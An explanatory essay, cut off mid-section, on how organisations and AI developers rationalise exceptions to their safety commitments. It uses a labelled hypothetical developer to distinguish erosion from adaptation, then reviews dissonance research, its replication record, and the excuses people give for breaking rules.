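# How organisations rationalise exceptions to safety commitments, and whether safety frameworks erode over time

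## Safety commitments, exceptions and what counts as erosion

A safety commitment is a stated promise to do, or not do, something for safety under given conditions. An airline may promise to ground any aircraft with a cracked engine blade; a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may promise not to release a new model until it has tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Organisations sometimes break, waive or rewrite these commitments. The people who approve such departures usually believe they have good reasons, and often they do. At other times they are rationalising, which means that something else, such as a launch date, drove the choice, and they found reasons for it that they believe. Researchers who study industrial accidents and financial losses have long asked whether standards erode through many such decisions, each of which seemed defensible when it was made. The question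 now applies to AI as well, because the leading developers have published policies since 2023 on the severe risks of their models, and some have already revised them.

### Why decide in advance

A safety commitment ties a decision made under pressure to a judgement that people made before the pressure arrived. By launch week, a company may have promised customers a date, a rival may have just released something better, and the staff who would have to wait may have spent a year on the product. The hazard may be exactly what it was months earlier, but a company that judges each case as it comes up has to assess it under these pressures.

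Drafters who set a commitment early have to guess about models that nobody has built and tests that nobody has tried. The commitment has to be open to change so that those guesses aren't locked in, but it achieves nothing if anyone can drop it in launch week. Most disputes in this subject arise because the person asking for a change usually knows more than the drafters did and usually has more to gain from the change.

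Commitments also let outsiders predict what a company will do, provided the wording is firm enough. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best score was 34% and the median 18%. Much of the wording was too vague for a reader to tell whether a developer had kept its word. For the most important actions, including pausing development, the policies used phrases such as "may consider", which do not bind the developer to act.

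### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on severe risks, with capability thresholds, required tests and required safeguards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The central commitment is that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before it goes further. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, one threshold is the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff run automated tests, with preset scores that indicate a model may have crossed the threshold, and compile the results in a Capabilities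 Report. A Safeguards Report then lists the ways the harm could come about, the protection against each and how well it works. An internal group reviews both reports and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership decides. Test scores alone do not determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, because OpenAI reserves a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. For its higher "Critical" thresholds, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and it committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards.

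The examples from here on use an invented developer, Calder, which has published this commitment: "If a model scores 50% or more on our virus-laboratory test, we will not release it until an outside team has spent thirty days trying to defeat its safeguards and we have fixed every serious flaw the team finds." The commitment includes a test (the virus-laboratory test), a threshold (50%), a required safeguard (thirty days of outside attack, with repairs) and a decision (whether to release). Calder's new model scores 58%. Twelve days into the outside team's work, the company wants to launch.

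### Five ways a commitment gives way

Calder might simply launch without approval. That would be an unapproved breach, where a breach is any conduct that does not meet a commitment in force. It could happen by accident, since the product team may have miscounted the days. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, lists among its own past lapses a round of tests that it completed three days late. California's law SB-53 now provides for fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

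Calder might instead ask permission. An exception is a decision to proceed without meeting a commitment, and a formal, recorded exception is a waiver. The company's safety committee reads the outside team's interim notes and signs a memo that allows release on day twelve, on condition that staff watch all biology-related use of the model for the remaining eighteen days. The launch still breaches the thirty-day rule, but the memo records who approved the exception and why, so someone can count it later.

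A reinterpretation keeps a commitment's wording but changes what it covers. For example, Calder's lawyers conclude that a "preview" for 200,000 paying subscribers is not a release. Such ambiguity often begins innocently. In April 2026, Anthropic had to clarify that a threshold about doubling the rate of progress referred to progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The danger comes when an organisation settles the meaning at a time when one reading would let it release a product.

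A reclassification leaves the rule and its meaning unchanged but moves a hazard out of the group the rule covers. Calder decides that virus work needs more study before its framework can cover it. The model still scores 58%, but the framework no longer requires Calder to act on the score. OpenAI made this kind of change in 2025, when it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from the categories that trigger safeguards to a group for further research. It argued that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

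Last, Calder can amend the framework to require ten days of outside testing instead of thirty. An amendment is easy to see if the developer publishes a redline, a copy with every change marked. Amending the framework can also be the most honest option for a company that already knows it will not keep the old promise.

In all five cases the public gets the same model on day twelve, but only the unapproved breach and the waiver clearly violate Calder's own text. After a reinterpretation, a reclassification or an amendment, Calder can report full compliance, and by its own reading that is true. Counting breaches to judge whether a framework has eroded would therefore miss three of the five cases.

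Some frameworks also include exceptions that can let a company reduce its protections without breaching the framework. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not implement at once, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels" until they were ready. OpenAI has a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards in light of what competitors have already released. OpenAI may use it only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

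### Who can approve a departure

An approval body is the person or committee with authority to grant exceptions, judge compliance or approve changes to the policy. Calder's safety committee does all three, but real developers divide these tasks among different people or committees.

The first body at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. Under the 2025 framework, it approves the descriptions of how each harm might happen, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The same people therefore interpret the framework and assess the product. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendation on safeguards, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees both. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security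 practices* (2024) announced that this would become an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes the roles of these bodies somewhat more loosely, saying that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

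Changes to the text follow a different path, at least for the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy Californian and European law and published in May 2026. The Safety Advisory Group, executive leadership and five named officers, including the General Counsel, may propose updates, and the legal department runs the process. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited "for oversight", a weaker term than approval. OpenAI must publish the changes and its justifications within thirty days of the update, so the public may learn the reasons after the change. The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach, according to OpenAI (2026), but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing a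 new version.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first framework committed the company to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer. The May 2025 version kept the post. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects part of Anthropic's board, has newer powers. Anthropic explains that since April 2026 the Trust may request external review of the company's Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from its deployed models. The Trust also approves the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers do not include a vote on whether to release a model. External review still has its own section in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

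In the rest of the industry, it is harder for an outsider to tell who would approve an exception. METR found some provision for accountability in ten of the twelve frameworks of March 2025, all but xAI's and Nvidia's. But such a provision need not identify who decides, and Stelling and colleagues judged that final decision and veto rights were generally unclear. The median score they gave developers for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve developers also scored zero on the involvement of internal auditors.

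### Telling erosion from adaptation

Erosion is a loss of protection that builds up over exceptions or revisions and that new evidence about the risk does not justify. Adaptation is a change to a commitment that new evidence does justify, whether it loosens or tightens the text. Both can produce the same wording. Stelling and colleagues thought that some developers' commitments had weakened without clear justification, and warned that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening unless developers publish change logs with reasons. When reasons are available, four questions help distinguish the two.

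A reason for relaxing a safety commitment may reflect new evidence about the risk, or only that complying has become harder. Suppose outside teams have attacked four Calder models for thirty days each and have never found a serious flaw after day nine. That is evidence about the risk, and it supports a shorter testing period. If the only change is that customers are impatient, waiting is harder for the company, but the model is as dangerous as before. Some reasons fall in between. When Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six, it argued that a rushed schedule produced worse tests, which is a claim about the quality of the tests, not the level of risk. Such claims can be correct, but they need their own evidence.

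It also matters whether the company gave its reason before the deadline was close. An argument for ten days that Calder's staff wrote in January, with no model near the threshold, came from people who did not yet know which launch it would help. The same argument deserves less trust if it first appears on day twelve. A company gets little credit for simply announcing that a text will change. In April 2025, when it had no model at the Critical level, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before reaching that level, but it did not say on what grounds or in which direction. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical model on 1 September 2026, less than a year and a half later.

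A third check is whether the company would have accepted the same reason for tightening a commitment. Calder's scientists may object that scores on the laboratory test vary by eight points between runs, so a model that scored 54 might really be a 46. But a model that scored 46 might also really be a 54, and a company that excuses the first model on this ground should hold back the second. If a company counts uncertainty only in favour of release, uncertainty is probably not what is driving its decision. OpenAI reports having taken the more cautious approach, treating models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

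The last question is whether the company replaced the lost protection with something equally strong. Calder might cut outside testing from thirty days to ten and add a monitoring system that caught 95 of 100 staged attacks in trials. Whether that makes up for the lost twenty days is debatable, since the two protections can't be measured in the same unit, but the trial results give reviewers something to assess. A promise to develop a monitoring system would come with no such results, and Stelling and colleagues found that developers tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance.

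The answers can conflict. Calder may have looked for evidence only once the launch was in danger and still found good evidence. The evidence should then probably count for more than the timing, because people with a motive are sometimes right. The timing is still a reason to have someone without that motive check the work.

A single loosening proves neither erosion nor adaptation. Erosion is cumulative by definition, and a developer that learns from experience will sometimes loosen a rule, because first drafts contain mistakes in both directions. Suppose Calder's drafters were as likely to set a rule too strict as too lax, and later revisions followed the evidence alone. Any one revision would then loosen the text half the time, and five loosenings in a row would occur only about 3% of the time, which would be grounds for suspicion. But if the drafters had deliberately leaned towards caution,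 so that four corrections in five ought to loosen the text, the same run would occur about a third of the time. Even a run of loosenings therefore means little until a reviewer knows how cautious the first version was and what reasons the company recorded at each step. Small steps can also obscure a large change. If Calder cut its testing period from thirty days to ten in four revisions of five days each, a reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one would see a five-day cut each time, and would have to compare the first version with the latest to see that two-thirds of the testing had gone.

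## How people adjust their beliefs after breaking their own standards

Telling erosion from adaptation depends heavily on the reasons people give, and people sometimes come to believe a reason because they have already acted on it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance theory, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. It holds that people feel discomfort when they hold inconsistent beliefs or act against their beliefs, and that they try to reduce this discomfort. If the theory is right, an official who approves an exception despite misgivings may have fewer of them a month later, even though nobody has learned anything new about the hazard. Psychologists have tested the theory for nearly seventy years, mostly on students, and some of its most famous evidence now looks weak.

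### From an inconsistency to a changed belief

Suppose the chair of Calder's safety committee helped write the thirty-day rule because she believed a shorter outside test would miss dangerous flaws. On day twelve she signs the waiver, and Calder releases the model. She still believes thirty days are necessary, but she knows she approved a launch after twelve. According to the theory, this conflict makes her uncomfortable, more so if the rule matters to her, and the discomfort pushes her to resolve the conflict.

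She can do that in four ways. She can change her conduct by withdrawing the waiver, or change her belief by deciding that twelve days are enough. She can also keep the belief and add others that support the launch, such as that the staff monitoring the model will catch anything the testers missed. Or she can play the matter down by telling herself that one test is a small part of the company's safety work. *Dissonance and Decision-Making Mistakes in the Age of Risk*, an article that applies the theory to policymakers, treats a change of conduct as the rational but comparatively rare response. A smoker who knows that smoking causes cancer could quit, but may find it easier to decide that he doesn't smoke enough to get it.

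Festinger thought that a person will choose, roughly, whichever of these meets the least resistance. Conduct is hard to change when it is already in the past, when other people saw it, or when reversing it would mean a loss. A belief is hard to change when it rests on facts that anyone can check, or when many other beliefs depend on it. The chair could withdraw the waiver only by pulling a product that customers are already using. Her belief in thirty days is easier to revise because it is a forecast about flaws that nobody has found yet. If the outside team had found a serious flaw on day eleven, it would have been much harder for her to believe that the model was safe. If Festinger was right, people should revise their judgements about safety most easily when they have the least evidence, and evidence about new technology is often thin.

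The amount of dissonance also depends on how good a reason the person had for acting. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, expressed this as the ratio D / (D + C), where D is the combined weight of everything the person knows that conflicts with the act, and C is the combined weight of everything that supports it, including any pressure or reward. If the chair's objections to the launch have a weight of 4 and she signed after a mild request from the product team, with a weight of 1, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If the chief executive had instead threatened to dismiss her, with a weight of 12, it would be 4/16, or 0.25. Nobody can measure these weights in real units, so the formula is useful only for showing the direction of the effect. Heavy pressure leaves a person with less need to change her mind, because the pressure explains what she did, so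 the greatest change should come when the pressure was only just enough to make her act.

### Paying students to lie

Festinger and Carlsmith tested this prediction on 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, first loading spools onto a tray and emptying it, then turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. In two of the three groups, the experimenter then pretended that an assistant had failed to turn up and offered the student money to fill in, $1 in one group and $20 in the other. The job was to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks had been interesting and fun. The third group, the control, wasn't offered the job. Afterwards, an interviewer who didn't know which group a student belonged to asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

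The control group rated the tasks −0.45 on average. Students who had lied for $20 gave a similar average rating of −0.05, while those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35. Each average came from twenty students, and the $1 group differed significantly from both of the others. The smaller payment produced the larger change, the opposite of what we would expect if a bigger reward simply made people believe the lie more. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was reason enough to tell a small lie, whereas a student who had lied for $1 could feel better by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad.

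They also checked whether the $1 students had persuaded themselves by arguing harder. Two raters who didn't know the payments scored recordings of the conversations, and the $20 students scored slightly higher on all five measures, including persuasiveness. There was also weak evidence that the $1 students reduced dissonance by seeing the study as more important. The experimenter had said that the experiment needed the lie, and the $1 students rated the study's scientific importance somewhat higher than the $20 students did, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

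Two details of the design matter when applying the result to an organisation. On the way to the interview, the experimenter told every student that most participants had found the tasks quite interesting. The researchers included this remark to make it easier for students to persuade themselves, so the experiment shows what people do when somebody has already suggested a convenient belief to them. The researchers also dropped eleven students from the analysis, seven from the $1 group and four from the $20 group. Some had seen through the story, three had refused the money and two had told the woman the truth. Excluding them was reasonable, because most had not experienced the situation being studied. But it also removed some of the students most likely to keep their opinion, and more of them from the $1 group, which had produced the striking result.

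### Rival explanations

Other psychologists accepted the result but disputed its cause. Their explanations imply different things about who will rationalise an exception and when.

Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that people change their beliefs in this way without needing to feel discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people infer their own attitudes much as an onlooker would, from their actions and the circumstances. An onlooker who sees a student paid $20 to praise a task learns little about the student's opinion, but if the payment is only $1, the onlooker may conclude that the student liked the task. Bem suggested that the student reasons about himself in the same way. On this account, the chair of Calder's committee would think, "I signed it, so I must have considered it safe." She should reach that conclusion without distress, and mainly if she had no firm view beforehand.

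In 1974, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave participants a pill with no active ingredient before they wrote an essay against their own views. Participants who expected the pill to make them tense changed their attitudes much less, presumably because they blamed the pill for how they felt. This counts against Bem's self-perception theory as a complete explanation, because what participants were told about the pill shouldn't have mattered if they felt nothing. Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper later proposed that self-perception explains small departures from a person's view, while dissonance explains positions the person would normally reject. On this account, an official who cuts a test by one day might infer that she is flexible about dates, while one who cuts it by eighteen days would have reason to feel uncomfortable.

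Elliot Aronson kept the idea that discomfort leads people to adjust their beliefs, but he attributed the discomfort to a conflict between their conduct and their view of themselves as competent and decent. People with a low opinion of their own integrity feel less of this conflict. On this self-consistency account, conscientious officials are the most likely to persuade themselves that a breach was justified, because they find it hard to accept that they behaved carelessly.

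Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory, from the 1980s, implies that people with high self-regard should rationalise less, not more as Aronson's account implies. Steele thought that people want to see themselves as good overall and don't need to repair each inconsistency, so those with high self-regard have more to fall back on. In 1983, he and Thomas Liu reported that participants changed their attitudes less after they had a chance to affirm another value that was important to them. If the chair can recall that she blocked a dangerous release last year, she may be able to admit that this waiver was a mistake.

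Cooper and Fazio argued in 1984 that people feel dissonance when they hold themselves responsible for a harmful result they could have foreseen, and that inconsistency is not the trigger. On this view, the chair would feel dissonance if she had been free to refuse the waiver and knew what a missed flaw might lead to. She would feel little if the chief executive had made the decision, or if nobody could have expected the harm. Anything that makes responsibility less clear, such as a committee vote, would then reduce her need to change her beliefs about the risk.

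### When reminders change conduct instead

In the experiments so far, people who acted against a belief then changed the belief. Jeff Stone, Aronson and colleagues (1994) tested what happens when the belief is harder to give up than the behaviour. They recruited 72 sexually active students and had some of them record a speech urging teenagers to use condoms. Some students also had to recall times they had failed to use one themselves. All of them then had a chance to buy condoms cheaply, out of the experimenter's sight.

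Of the students who had both made the speech and recalled their lapses, 83% bought condoms, compared with 33% of those who had only made the speech, 50% of those who had only recalled their lapses and 44% of those who had done neither. The students who had done both couldn't undo their lapses, and having just argued for condoms on camera, they could hardly decide that condoms didn't matter, so the easiest thing left to change was what they did next. An earlier experiment by Chris Ann Dickerson and colleagues (1992) used the same method to save water. Swimmers who signed an appeal for shorter showers and answered questions about their own wasteful habits then showered for under four minutes on average, compared with about five for swimmers who had done neither.

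Stone and colleagues also used this method to test Steele's idea that any good deed can make people feel better about breaking their own standards. Most of the students who were made to feel hypocritical donated to a homeless shelter when that was the only option, but most bought condoms when they could do either. People seem willing to settle for feeling good in general, but they prefer to fix the inconsistency when they can.

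These experiments suggest a simple precaution for an approval body. Before voting on another waiver, the chair could restate in her own words why the thirty-day rule exists and then list the times she has set it aside. That might make her keep the rule, but the evidence is thin. Each group in the condom experiment had eighteen students, so the gap between 83% and 50% comes to six people. Buying condoms for a few coins is also much easier than delaying a product that an employer wants to sell, and nobody was pressing the students not to buy them.

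### How well the evidence has held up

After the 1950s, most researchers switched from varying the payment to varying participants' freedom to refuse. In the usual experiment, students write an essay against their own views. The experimenter reminds some of them that taking part is voluntary and just tells the others to write. Students who felt free to refuse can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and change their attitudes more. Psychologists call this method induced compliance, and for decades it provided much of the evidence for dissonance theory.

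*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this paradigm so far, with 4,898 participants recruited at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The researchers fixed their methods and main analyses in advance. In nearly all the laboratories, two groups of students argued for higher tuition fees, one after a reminder that they could refuse and the other on instruction. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for a university committee to look into. The students then gave their opinion of the fee increase on a scale from 1 to 9. After exclusions, the main comparison included 3,822 participants.

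Students who received the reminder rated their freedom to refuse at 6.50 out of 9, compared with 4.44 among those who had only received an instruction. But the reminder made no detectable difference to their opinions, which averaged 2.60 and 2.66 in the two groups. Students who had written about other topics averaged 2.14, so arguing for the increase had a small effect. The team had adapted a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Cooper, which had ten people in each group and reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. The replication found essentially no effect of choice, and an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation from writing the essay.

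The effect was small. Among students who gave their opinion both some weeks before the experiment and right after it, those who wrote an essay arguing for higher fees, knowing they could refuse, moved up the nine-point scale by an average of 1.00 point. Those who wrote about something else moved up by 0.47. The essay therefore accounts for roughly half a point, and the students who wrote it were still firmly against paying more.

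Vaidis and colleagues also asked the students how they had felt. Both groups that argued for higher fees reported more discomfort and inner conflict than the third group, which Bem's theory does not easily explain. But the results didn't show that discomfort caused the change of opinion. Among the students who argued for the increase after the reminder, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to it, and taking discomfort into account made the effect of the essay slightly larger rather than smaller. Timing may partly explain this, because the questions about feelings came after the questions about opinion, and students who had already changed their minds may have felt better by then. The team also could not rule out that the students had persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments, which would not require any discomfort.

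This result weakens Cooper and Fazio's account most, because that account gives free choice a central role. It weakens Festinger's original idea, that inconsistency itself is the problem, less. The replication did not vary payment, so it did not test the contrast between $1 and $20, which still rests largely on small studies done when methods were looser. Replying to critics in *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) concluded that the wider dissonance literature has the same problems, with samples too small to give reliable answers and little open sharing of data and methods.

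A second large group of studies has a statistical flaw. In these free-choice experiments, people rank a set of items, choose between two that they ranked close together, and then rank them all again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls, which psychologists long explained as people justifying their choice to themselves. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences have changed. A ranking measures a person's preferences imprecisely, and their choice gives more information about those preferences. If someone ranks one picture seventh and another ninth but then chooses the ninth, the first ranking was probably a little off. A second ranking would tend to correct it even if choosing had no effect.

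Chen and Risen demonstrated this with eighty students and fifteen art prints. Half the students chose between their seventh and ninth prints before ranking the set again, and the other half chose only after the second ranking. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the first group and 1.75 places in the second, where the students didn't yet know they would have to choose. The two figures did not differ significantly. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the general theorem behind the objection was wrong as stated, and noted that the effect also appears in designs that should avoid the flaw. Choice may therefore still change preferences to some extent. But Chen and Risen's experiment doesn't depend on their theorem, and older free-choice studies can't show how much of the movement the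 choice caused.

Studies of real safety decisions face the same problem. Suppose that officials who signed exceptions think the risks were low, while colleagues who refused to sign think they were high. The officials who signed may have done so because they already thought the risks were low, so the difference alone doesn't show that signing changed their minds.

The most vivid evidence for dissonance has held up worst. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. No flood or saucers came. According to the book, the believers decided that their own goodness had saved the world, kept their faith and began seeking converts, which they had previously avoided. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) argues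 from newly unsealed archives that the book's central claims are false and that the three psychologists knew it. He says the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and that one leading member, a physician, lost his job shortly beforehand after trying to convert his patients. Martin later recanted and the group soon broke up. Kelly also reports that the researchers, who had joined the group in disguise, invented psychic messages, and that Riecken later admitted he had "precipitated" the climactic events.

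Later studies had already cast doubt on the story. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden followed a Pentecostal group through a failed prophecy in the early 1960s and found that its members did not rush to win converts. None of this refutes the theory as a whole, since a believer who gives up a failed prophecy has also resolved an inconsistency. But unless someone says in advance which belief will change, the theory is weak because it can explain both a group that keeps its prophecy and one that drops it. The story still appears in writing about policy. *Dissonance and Decision-Making Mistakes in the Age of Risk* repeats it as an example of people who claim credit when a predicted disaster doesn't happen.

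### One official after the waiver

There is reasonable evidence that the chair of Calder's committee would feel discomfort after signing. Students in the replication who argued against their own view felt slightly worse than students who wrote about something else, at about 2.1 compared with 1.9 on a five-point scale of discomfort. We can only guess how strongly a senior official would feel it. She has far more at stake than a student writing a five-minute essay, but she also has more to excuse her, including loyalty to colleagues, a legitimate role in the decision and perhaps a long habit of approving imperfect things.

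The replication also gives some support to the idea that her belief will shift towards what she did. The memo is probably the closest match to the laboratory task. The students believed a university committee would use their arguments, and Calder's chair has to explain in writing why a launch on day twelve is acceptable. Writing that explanation may shift her opinion a little, either through discomfort or because she finds her own arguments convincing. An effect of the size Vaidis and colleagues found would not turn a firm opponent of early release into a supporter, but it could matter if she was already close to supporting it.

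It is much less certain whether it matters how the official came to sign. The older studies suggest that an official who gave in to gentle persuasion will rationalise more than one who acted under orders. That remains possible, because Festinger and Carlsmith's payment result still stands. But the replication found no difference between students who felt free to refuse and students who had only received an instruction, so this prediction is too uncertain to base a safeguard on.

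If the chair now believes that twelve days are tolerable, she may approve the next exception more easily, and perhaps a larger one after that, but this is extrapolation. Festinger and Carlsmith, like Vaidis and colleagues, measured opinions within minutes of a single act, so they didn't test whether the change lasts for months or whether a second act adds to it. The students also decided alone, while the chair sits with colleagues who may challenge her reasons or supply her with better ones. *Dissonance and Decision-Making Mistakes in the Age of Risk* predicts that policymakers under dissonance will deny failures, look for supporting information and rely less on outside experts. It illustrates this with examples from the Iraq war but doesn't test it.

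A change in her belief could also be ordinary learning. If the outside team's last eighteen days turn up nothing, she ought to worry less about short tests. Distinguishing learning from rationalisation requires knowing what she thought before she signed. If she writes down on day eleven that there is a 20% chance that the remaining tests will reveal a serious flaw, then lowers it to 5% on day thirteen without any new results, no evidence supports the change. A single drop could still be noise because, as Chen and Risen noted, people's estimates vary even when their views don't. A consistent drop over many decisions would be much stronger evidence of rationalisation if it didn't also appear among members who had voted against the waivers.

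## The justifications people give for a breach

An official who signs a waiver usually has to explain it to her colleagues and to herself. People give similar explanations for breaking rules, whether they are teenagers who steal cars or managers who pay bribes. Criminologists, psychologists and management researchers have each drawn up lists of these explanations, and the lists overlap heavily. Readers can use them to recognise a familiar excuse in a safety memo, but an explanation that appears on the lists is sometimes a good reason.

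### Three lists of excuses

In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) tried to explain why teenagers break laws they believe in. They proposed that delinquents accept the rule but claim an exemption from it. The law itself allows exemptions, such as self-defence, and delinquents stretch them further than a court would. Sykes and Matza doubted the influential theory that delinquents belonged to a subculture that reversed respectable values, because many delinquents felt guilty after an arrest, admired honest people and refused to steal from friends.

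Sykes and Matza called these justifications techniques of neutralisation, because they neutralise disapproval, including the offender's own. They described five. A person may deny responsibility, deny that the act did any harm, claim that the victim deserved it, attack the people who condemn the act, or appeal to a higher loyalty, such as never betraying a friend.

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people switch off self-censure when they violate their own standards. He described eight mechanisms. People can give a harmful act a worthy purpose, give it a milder name or compare it with something worse. They can shift responsibility to whoever gave the order, or spread it across a group. They can ignore or play down the harm, treat the victims as less than human, or blame them for what happened. In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise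 of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) studied these mechanisms in schoolchildren, but the mechanisms also appear in companies. *Talking Ourselves Into It*, an article in Darden Ideas to Action, from the University of Virginia's business school, mentions Wells Fargo employees who opened fake bank accounts and called it "gaming" rather than "fraud".

Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, asked how corruption becomes routine in a company. They adopted most of Sykes and Matza's techniques and included others. One is "legality", where people argue that they may do anything the rules don't expressly forbid. Another is the "metaphor of the ledger", a phrase from the sociologist Carl Klockars, where people treat good deeds as credit that offsets a bad one.

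The table below merges the three lists. The last column gives an example of what a Calder employee might say on day twelve to defend an early launch.

| Justification | Neutralisation | Moral disengagement | Rationalisation of corruption | Example at Calder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is within the letter of the rule | No close match | Euphemistic labelling, in part | Legality | "A preview for subscribers isn't a release." |
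| No one was harmed | Denial of injury | Ignoring or distorting the consequences | Denial of injury | "We cut the test short on three earlier models and nothing happened." |
| Someone else decided | Denial of responsibility | Displacement or diffusion of responsibility | Denial of responsibility | "The committee signed it. I only prepared the notes." |
| A higher purpose requires it | Appeal to higher loyalties | Moral justification | Appeal to higher loyalties | "Vaccine researchers need this model now." |
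| Our record earns us this one | No close match | No close match | Metaphor of the ledger | "We held back two launches last year." |
| The rule was badly written | Condemnation of the condemners, in part | No close match | Social weighting, in part | "Whoever chose thirty days had never run one of these tests." |

The table leaves out excuses that blame the victim, because the people a dangerous model might harm have usually done nothing to Calder. Sykes and Matza also noticed that people easily lose sight of a victim who is absent, unknown or abstract. This observation fits safety decisions much better, because the victims of an undiscovered flaw would be strangers and may never exist. The table also leaves out comparisons with less careful competitors, which raise separate questions.

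The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ashforth and Anand started from Sykes and Matza's work. *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (Kaptein and van Helvoort, 2018) provides a broader check. It collects 1,251 different excuses from academic and professional writing and sorts them into four groups, depending on whether people distort the facts, reject the norm, blame the circumstances or plead their own weakness. When nine academics and practitioners placed thirty examples among the model's sixty finer categories, their answers matched Kaptein and van Helvoort's 85% of the time, so people can apply the scheme fairly consistently.

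Kaptein and van Helvoort also order the four groups by how much a person concedes in using each excuse. A Calder manager who calls the model's score of 58% a measurement error concedes nothing. If that fails, she can say that the thirty-day rule doesn't suit this model, but then she accepts the score. If she blames an impatient chief executive, she also accepts that the rule applied, and if she pleads exhaustion, she accepts part of the blame too. Nobody has to follow this sequence, and a person can have several honest reasons. But if a manager gives a new reason each time a reviewer rejects the last one, and still recommends the same launch, the recommendation probably didn't depend on any of them.

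Researchers disagree about whether justifications help to cause breaches or only follow them. Sykes and Matza thought that a justification often comes first and makes the act possible. If so, a committee that challenges the justification in time might prevent the breach. If people find their reasons only afterwards, the reasons are better evidence of how they live with the decision than of why they made it. In *Why or why not?*, Rabl and Kühlmann (2009) used a business game that gave school and university students a chance to act corruptly. The students' justifications mostly stressed their good intentions. These justifications were not related to important personal factors behind corruption, so Rabl and Kühlmann doubted that justifications helped to cause it. But the researchers measured them only after the game, so they couldn't test which came first.

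### When the safety question drops out

People need an excuse only if they notice that they are breaking a standard. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick argued in 2004 that people often don't notice, because of what they called ethical fading, in which people lose sight of the moral side of a decision and see only a business or engineering problem. Suppose the agenda for Calder's launch meeting lists the eighteen missing days of testing as "schedule variance" and puts the cost of waiting at $2 million. Everyone at the meeting can discuss these figures competently and honestly without asking what an undiscovered flaw might do.

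Tenbrunsel and Messick tested part of this idea in an experiment published in 1999. Participants played managers deciding whether to keep an agreement to cut pollution. Those who faced a small penalty for cheating cooperated less than those who faced none, apparently because the penalty led them to see the choice as a matter of cost. A modest fine for breaching a safety framework could in principle have the same effect, though a company, unlike the participants, has lawyers and a reputation to think about.

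In *Fading of Safety Awareness*, Ziskoven, de Bree and colleagues (2025) looked for ethical fading in the Dutch petrochemical industry. In early 2023, they interviewed 21 managers, supervisors, operators and safety specialists at five companies, in sixteen sessions. They grouped the statements into themes, and two researchers coded part of the material separately to check whether they agreed.

Participants mentioned money less often than wanting to get home, finish a job or avoid looking difficult, and several described the change of shift as a dangerous time. One supervisor described a technician who had replaced part of a pump on the Friday before Carnival and left eight bolts loose. The next team found the leak on Sunday, when it used the pump for a very poisonous substance. In another case, a worker climbed an installation alone at one in the morning, near the end of his last shift, and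 found that his breathing set lacked a hose. He carried on and fell ill, although the job could have waited two weeks. A colleague thought he had been too keen to finish something his own shift had discovered.

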